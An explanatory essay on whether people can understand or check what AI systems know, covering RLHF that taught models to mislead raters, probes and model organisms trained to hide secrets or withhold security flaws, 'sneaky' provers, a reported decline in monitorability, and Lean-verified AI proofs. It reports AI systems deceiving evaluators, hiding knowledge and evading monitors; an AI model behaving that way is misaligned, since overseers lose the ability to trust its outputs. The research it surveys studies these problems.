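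For instance, Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says 7. Unknown to her, tiny machines in his brain made him choose it. The AI may explain his choice as random, because Alice has no better idea of how people pick numbers. But suppose the machines have also replaced the part of his brain that remembers facts. When she asks him for the capital of France, they make him say "Paris". The AI must not tell her that he answered correctly because he learned it at school. Alice has a definite idea of how people remember facts, and in this case it is wrong.

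The reason for the restriction is partly practical. If a reporter's answer is that the diamond is in the vault when a thief has it, everyone can agree that the training method failed, but researchers could argue indefinitely about what counts as an honest answer about miasma. Christiano and colleagues also think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If people can find out whether they are safe, healthy and free from interference, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves, who will have had longer to think.

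Narrow elicitation would help the electricity company more than one might expect. "Will any district lose power on a hot evening with a line down?" is a clear question, even if the reasons for the answer are incomprehensible. But the engineers would still have to think of asking it, and narrow elicitation would not help with a loss they could not understand. Waiting for wiser people works only if the loss is reversible and people will eventually be able to understand the ideas involved.

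### Training on human ratings

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can teach a model to look right without being right. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers trained both models to score well on stand-ins for human ratings, then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write their own tests.

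Accuracy hardly changed. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the story questions, depending on the stand-in, and by 14.3 points for the programs. People also accepted wrong work more often:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific stand-in | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general stand-in | 46.7% | 70.2% |
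| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters were making an effort. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. But its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the raters relied more on testing them, and some of the programs passed every test the raters wrote. This is a little like the obscure account of the grid settings, though nobody showed that the model wrote obscurely to win approval.

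Later work gives good reason to doubt these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. In roughly 87% of cases, the model could not have found the right answer in the remaining text. The stand-in for the raters did not receive the story at all, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

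Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the story experiments with complete stories, a newer model and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49%, no better than guessing between two answers, to 72%. The model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return. This suggests that the missing text was not the only cause, although their summary attributes the effect entirely to missing information. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings.

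*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that they hid the story from the stand-in because real raters don't have time to check a long article. They still maintain that the model learned to mislead people without anyone intending it to.

The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but the experiment is still relevant to cases where raters cannot tell what is true. A rater faced with an incomprehensible idea is rather like someone judging an argument about a story without seeing the story. The comparison does not extend to the AI, because a system with an incomprehensible idea might have access to the truth, whereas the model in the story experiments often did not.

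### Looking inside the model

Overseers who can't trust what a model says could try to read what it knows from its internal workings. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Other researchers had built a similar probe to catch a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound program, that probe picked out the flawed one about 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the models they had trained. Perhaps those models did not represent their own mistakes as mistakes, so the probe had nothing to find.

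More recent experiments give a model something to hide. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They looked at which words a model would predict if its calculation stopped at an earlier layer. In one model, the secret word, "smile", stood out at around layers 30 to 37.

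Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared this technique with several others. They trained one family of models to keep a secret word, a second to follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and a third to know the user's gender but deny knowing it. A smaller AI model, acting as auditor, had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Techniques that involved looking inside the models consistently helped, but the most effective ones didn't involve this. In one of these, the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is", let the model finish the sentence, and showed the auditor the result. This works only if the model can put what it is hiding into words.

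Other researchers have tried to get closer to the original problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with judges of varying quality, in the hope that it will later answer as it would for an ideal judge. But a model could learn to do this by imitating a very good judge, which would make it much like the improved human simulator. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models that withhold what they know only when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer. Such a model might, for example, find security flaws in code and not report them. This makes for a more realistic test, because the model misbehaves only where the overseer's labels would not help. The models are meant for testing future methods.

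None of these experiments seems to have involved something the evaluators had no concept for. Cywiński and colleagues came closest with the coded instructions, since they deliberately chose an auditor that could not read the code. But the instructions were things like "reply in Polish", which the auditor would have understood at once in plain English. Similarly, a programmer who has missed a security flaw usually understands it when someone points it out. If a probe found a strong signal inside a model that matched no word in any human language, researchers would know that the model was using something but would still have to learn what it was.

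## Whether people can be taught what a machine has learned

Someone who found such a signal might still be able to teach people what it stood for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four of the world's best chess players as pupils. They described the work first in a 2023 preprint and then in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

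AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Its neural network takes a position and produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search then follows those moves several steps ahead and chooses the line of play that turns out best.

### How the researchers found new chess concepts

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of useful knowledge that a learner can apply to a new task and that contains nothing irrelevant. For instance, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to find the beak on an unfamiliar bird.

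Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, $z$. The researchers assumed that one can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of these numbers by a weight and adding up the results. The weights form a vector $v$, and the total is $v^\top z$. To find the weights without knowing what they were looking for, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had tried and rejected. If AlphaZero chose a line because it increases some concept, the total should be higher along that line at every step. So they solved

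$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ comes from the chosen line after $t$ moves, $z_t^{-}$ comes from a rejected one, and $T$ is the length of the line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the sizes of the weights, makes most of them zero and so keeps the concept simple. (In practice the conditions need some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy all of them.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

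To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, counting the independent ways in which the positions varied. On the board itself the counts were almost equal, at 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters, but in layer 19 of the network they were 8,269 and 7,857. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The evidence is rather indirect, because the difference is only about 5% and the count is at best a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

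The search produced many candidates. Some were already familiar to chess players, and others applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each candidate was teachable. For each one, they collected positions in which the best line depended on it, and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts the researchers report, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

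They then tested whether the remaining concepts were new to humans. They extracted two sets of basic patterns, $u_i^h$ from human games and $u_i^a$ from AlphaZero's, and measured how closely they could rebuild each concept from either set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

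They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns did better for every number of patterns $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 or 18 in every thousand candidates passed both tests.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. It doesn't show that no human has thought of the concept, since a player might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

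### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, which were lines of play without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

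| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any set of whole-number changes that fits these counts. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests, though probably still real.

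The cause of the gain is harder to establish, because Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of grandmasters who saw different solutions or none. They split the puzzles at random, but with four per concept, the later ones could easily have been less difficult by chance. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned to expect strange moves in general rather than these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players look for surprising moves anyway. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as they had trained their student program on random positions. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

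One puzzle shows the kind of idea involved. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour looks like a waste of time, but it draws the pawn forward one square and leaves Black's king weaker. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, and comes out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

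A strong player who sees this line can understand why the move works. It is much less clear, even to the researchers, what the move has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. They describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's position for long-term ends, but admit that this may not capture it. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. The grandmaster may have learned to apply the concept to new cases, which is one part of understanding it, though nobody could say exactly what the concept was.

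The concept also seems to combine mostly familiar ideas. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old, and the surprise came from combining them in these positions. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players have fixed habits about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero places less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. So the study gives some reason to think that people can learn unfamiliar combinations of ideas they already have, but much less reason to think that they could learn something as foreign to them as voltage was to the Romans.

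The teachability test narrows the result further. Before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that they could not teach to a program. This was sensible, because they wanted to know whether people could learn anything at all from AlphaZero, and world champions have limited time for puzzles. But the test removed concepts that had already proved too hard for the program, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Teaching a program also doesn't guarantee that a person could learn the same thing, since the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero and had been developing the same kind of internal representation as its teacher.

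### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for the concepts of AI systems, much as chess players developed, over many years, the words that grandmasters use to discuss a game, such as "fork" and "pin". They think familiar words can mislead. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

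A useful word also has to be neither too specific nor too general. Hardly anyone needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues think an account of every calculation in a network would also be too specific.

They also propose a method for making such words. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word $w$ with its own embedding $E_w$, and collect prompts $x$ that contain the word, each with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. They then adjust only $E_w$, so as to minimise

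$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and $D$ is the collection of examples. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In two of their experiments, the researchers gave a model called Gemma a new word for something people wanted from it. In the first, Gemma never wrote answers as long as the researchers asked for, but often did when the request included a new word trained on long answers. In the second, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even a hundred guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. A new word meaning roughly "varied" greatly increased that chance.

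Their third experiment tested whether people could learn from the machine. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to stand for whatever distinguished high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. When they asked for a recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for a recipe that was extremely "not good", it refused on the grounds that dangerous recipes were not recommended. Gemma gave the "good" answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" answers 3.2. People can learn something about the model from this, but it is easy to say in ordinary English that Gemma gives enthusiastic answers high marks and refusals low ones.

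*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) went further and asked the model what its new words meant. The researchers trained a word to make the model give incorrect answers, then asked the model what such answers were like. A second model summarised the replies and correctly identified that the word called for incorrect answers. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), a model that had learned a word for single-sentence answers offered "lack" as a synonym. This makes little sense to an English speaker, but asking the model for "a lack answer" made its answers substantially shorter.

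An explanation can work on a model and still mean nothing to a person. A model could also give a clear, sensible definition that has little to do with how it uses the word. Researchers can detect this by replacing the word with the definition and checking whether the model behaves the same way. The researchers had an easier job than most overseers would, though, because they had chosen what most of the words should mean and could recognise a good definition.

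Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but they argue that using one would be hopelessly cumbersome, like describing what a house is every time one wanted to mention a house. If they are right, a new word mainly spares people from remembering a long description, and they could in principle have understood the concept without it. If no description would be enough, a new word will not help much by itself. A Roman engineer who learned to pronounce "voltage" would still have needed batteries, wires and practice to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and that a new word succeeds only when the concept lies just beyond what people already know.

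### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Teaching would be much easier if AI systems mostly arrived at concepts like ours. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, implies that they should. It holds, roughly, that the world lends itself to certain summaries, that a wide range of minds will learn them, and that many human concepts are among them. For example, someone deciding whether it is safe to cross a road needs to know the position and speed of an approaching lorry, but can ignore the positions of its atoms. Any mind trying to predict traffic, whether evolved or built, would benefit from the same simplification.

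AlphaZero provides some support for this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The rules of chess apparently make some ideas useful to anyone who plays well.

Comparing networks with each other also provides evidence. Two networks store the same things as different numbers, so researchers compare which items each network treats as similar. If a network trained on photographs puts cats closer to dogs than to lorries, and one trained on text does the same with the words, their representations match to that extent. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the idea that networks become more alike as they grow,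 even when they learn from different kinds of data, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Later work has made the evidence look weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, as described in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), objects that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which larger networks leave more room for. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that more capable networks do share more of the general structure of their representations, but that this convergence fades under stricter standards for agreement about distances.

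*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found them alike mainly in how they processed the input. It compares this to mammals, whose brains detect edges in similar ways but do very different things with the results. The models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of similarity. Since an untrained model has learned nothing about the world, a high score on this measure can't by itself show that two models have learned the same facts about it.

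The chess evidence is also open to more than one interpretation. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. Another explanation is that a layer close to the final decision retains only the information needed to choose a move, without a separate record of who controls the centre.

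Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as AI systems become superhuman, because such systems will by definition do things people don't yet know how to do. This shows that the systems will have something to teach, but not that people will be unable to learn it. But even very strong evidence that human and machine concepts converge would leave room for exceptions. An engineer could share nearly all her concepts with an AI system and still be unable to follow its design for the grid if the design depended on a concept she lacked.

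### What a language model can put into words

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can talk, which might make it a better teacher, but it may not be able to describe everything it represents. People can't either. For example, someone working out why an engine won't start can explain her reasoning, but not how she keeps her balance while leaning over it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division inside a model built by Anthropic. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a small part of brain activity that a person can report, hold in mind and use for many purposes, while the rest runs automatically. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how much a pattern of activity inside the model tends to change what the model goes on to write, averaged over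 many contexts. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, writes that this reveals which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it does so.

Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space, and argue that it works like a global workspace, with most of the model's processing happening outside it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the J-space lies in a band of layers in the middle of the network. The finding matters for teaching whether or not Claude is conscious.

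If Gurnee and colleagues are right, asking a model to explain itself can give overseers only limited information, even if the model is completely honest. The lens may help them find concepts the model could mention but hasn't. It would presumably be less useful for concepts the model has no words for, because it works by linking the model's activity to words.

Researchers could come to understand processes outside a model's J-space, even though the model itself can't describe them. Nobody can report how her own brain keeps her upright, but physiologists have learned a lot about it by studying other people's brains and ears. Something inside the J-space could still be hard to understand, just as a physicist may put an idea into words that hardly anyone else can follow.

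### Training the machine to be followed

Developers can also train the machine to be easier to follow, instead of teaching people to follow it. An output's legibility is how easily its intended reader can follow and check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tried to make a model's written solutions to grade-school maths problems more legible. They had found that training a model only to get the right answers could make its solutions harder to check.

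Their method uses a small model, the verifier, and two larger ones, the provers. It works in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. They train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. They train a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.
4. They train the verifier again, now with the new solutions as examples, and repeat the process.

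The sneaky prover is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. Without it, the helpful prover could win approval with tricks unrelated to clarity. Wen and colleagues' models also learned to convince a judge, but the helpful prover earns its full reward only when its answer is also right.

The verifier became harder to fool during training. The researchers then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check each one. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though only the small model had served as a judge in training. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. The same process therefore produces both a model that writes more clearly and a model that deceives people better, and developers would have to keep the deceptive one out of use.

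A model trained in this way is more legible but solves fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. A developer competing on test scores would have an obvious reason to avoid such training.

A model's reasoning can also become harder to follow without anyone choosing that. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitors were substantially less able to follow the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than that of earlier models, in a model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The company said that its evidence of the model evading monitors came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to do so, and that keeping such reasoning monitorable remained a core research goal.

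Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose a way to avoid the tax. They first train one model, the solver, only to be correct. They then train another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer.

The translator need not explain how the solver found its answer. This may not matter to someone who only has to check the answer, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to predict what the solver will do next, because the reasons she reads may not be the ones that produced the answer.

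Both methods also aim at checking rather than understanding, so a solution written for a small verifier could explain as little as the textbook proof about odd numbers. In grade-school maths, the researchers already know the right answers, which they need to train the verifier and reward the provers. Kirchner and colleagues hope later work will need few such answers or none. There is no answer key for the electricity company's design, and a translator trained on problems people can solve might write just as clearly when the design was wrong.

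## Proofs that are verified but not understood

In mathematics, people can check an answer that nobody knew in advance if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the proof had 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge published no readable paper with it.

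The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at numbers whose real part is exactly ½. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

At ten seconds a line, reading the proof once would take about 24 years of working days. Even Alpöge did not fully understand it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had taken his account of them from a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he made his announcement the day after Anthropic went public. Nobody had to take Alpöge's word for the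 proof, though in most fields an unreadable claim from an employee of a company with so much to gain would deserve a good deal of suspicion.

### What the four checks rule out

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. They had made four checks, which match the questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had recommended asking about any AI-generated proof eight days earlier, as Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Each check rules out a different way in which 17 million lines of code might fail to prove the Riemann Hypothesis:

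1. The statement is the right one. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the famous problem. The communities used the statement already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, which specialists in both Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof, so no files were missing and the code did not work only on Alpöge's computer.
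3. The code proves that statement. Somewhere in so much code, an author could redefine the zeta function, and the final theorem would then have the right name and the wrong meaning. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
4. The proof is valid. Several programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, checked every step. They worked from a plain record of the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with them.

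Mathlib's statement fits on one line. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit him. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

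The condition $s \neq 1$ is included because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. A careless choice in a detail like this can make a formal statement false or trivial. Programs can do nearly all of the last three checks, but only people who understand the mathematics can judge whether a formula means what it should.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log of his own checks on the day of the announcement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis was not itself added as an axiom. He also compared more than 8,000 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, to check for tampering.

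Five files exceeded one checker's limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two other checkers could not give a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so the company's AI helped both to find the proof and to test it. This is less worrying because anyone with a large enough computer can download the proof and repeat the tests. The fastest checker took less than four minutes.

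### How a program can check what nobody can follow

A mathematician who reads a proof in a journal has to understand a good deal of it, because the author leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof in Lean has no such gaps, and each step follows from earlier ones by one of a small number of fixed rules. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step fits its rule, without any information about what the theorem is for or why the author chose that route. Similarly, an auditor can check that each of ten million bank transfers left one account and reached another without knowing why anybody sent the money.

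People who accept the result therefore have to trust the kernel instead of reading the proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and they can compare it with other kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, because two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

This worked well for years, but *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how powerful AI models made people less comfortable with it. The models had become very good at finding bugs, and several turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers over a short period. AI systems were also writing longer and longer proofs. Some people began to wonder whether a system might find a bug and exploit it instead of doing the mathematics.

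Breitner calls this second worry theoretical. He has never seen an AI system try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. It is still reasonable to guard against this, since nobody asked Wen and colleagues' models to get wrong programs past human raters either.

Breitner's answer was a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of anything false. He finished it shortly before Alpöge's announcement. The guarantee holds if the usual axioms of set theory are sound, so it covers flaws in Lean's logic as well as mistakes in the program. He had earlier asked Claude to write a checker that would justify each step in a simpler logical system, but this was too slow to be practical.

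Someone must also check the proof that the checker is correct, and everyone ultimately relies on a few rules that they cannot justify by anything simpler. But that proof concerns one fixed program, so people can examine it once, without time pressure, and then use the program on any number of later proofs. They could never check human raters once and then rely on them in the same way, because raters' mistakes depend on what they are reading.

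### When the written argument and the code differ

Torres points out that the Riemann proof had no written version, so there was only the Lean code to check. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published both a paper and a Lean version of its proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the proof, a smooth outside force can cause a fluid that is initially smooth and at rest to develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth solution breaks down, in a finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company's model GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

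It is natural to assume that if the Lean version is valid, then so is the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that this does not follow, and show why with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, namely that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as

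$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

This factorisation is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. A student who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would have concluded that her own argument was right.

Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious differences in the Navier-Stokes proof. One step concerns an equation whose solution, $N^{-1}F$, depends on a known function $F$. The paper and the Lean code both limit how large the solution and its derivatives can be:

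$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Each expression between double bars measures the size of a function and its derivatives, up to the order shown. The paper's bound on $m$ derivatives of the solution uses $m + 4$ derivatives of $F$. The bound in the Lean code uses $m + 5$, so it is weaker. In another step, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

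They accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem, so the weaker estimate must have been good enough for that, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger estimate in another problem would be relying on a result that the Lean code does not establish. They also argue that, in general, translating mathematical writing faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the writing can be ambiguous. The concrete mismatches are more persuasive, because this general result, like the theorems Yampolskiy relied on, covers every possible text and reveals very little about any particular paper.

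Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, on a problem about six-dimensional spheres, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the result. Kakaes's *Transformation* quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid warning that mathematicians have only just begun to work out how the two proofs are connected.

The same gap will matter for the Riemann proof as soon as people try to learn from it, because they will read explanations that Lean's kernel doesn't check. An AI system could therefore supply a correct theorem with a mistaken account of why it is true, and readers might believe the account because Lean had verified the proof. The electricity company's engineers were inclined to trust six hundred pages simply because there were so many, and they would be even more inclined to trust a commentary on a certified proof.

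### Whether people will come to understand the proof

Nothing so far suggests that the Riemann proof is beyond human understanding in principle. Its length is poor evidence, because Lean code can be enormous even when people understand the mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, and took months to verify. Claude produced a Lean version in 11 days in August 2026, and it came to 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's technical account (2026). The two lengths are not quite comparable, since Wiles could cite other people's results and Lean code has to prove everything that Mathlib lacks. But number theorists can read Wiles's proof, even though its Lean version is about three quarters as long as the one for Riemann.

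Volunteers who examined Alpöge's code found a similar pattern. The final argument made up only 6.6% of it, according to IT Home's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest built the tools for that argument, including many established theories that nobody had put into Lean. The volunteers tried to delete everything the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8%, and they never got the smaller version to compile.

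Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic were far more successful. On 25 November they published a version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and a compact one of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sernau said he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it and packed it up again. Some parts also needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, while people mainly gave directions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran several checkers on the compact version and found no errors.

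At ten seconds a line, the compact version would take about five working weeks to read instead of 24 years. That is a remarkable reduction for five days' work, although such dense code would probably take far more than ten seconds a line. IT Home reports that no mathematician had read the new versions in full when Anthropic released them. Claude had shortened the proof by a factor of more than 200 before any human mathematician understood it. Superinteressante had written a few days before the release that shortening a proof requires understanding it.

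People have sometimes greatly shortened an AI system's argument once they understood it. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page paper proving a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who had called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written, said he had condensed the argument to half a page, Superinteressante reports. Most people would still find that half page incomprehensible, because following it may take years of training. But the shorter version suggests that much of the original difficulty came from the writing as well as the mathematics.

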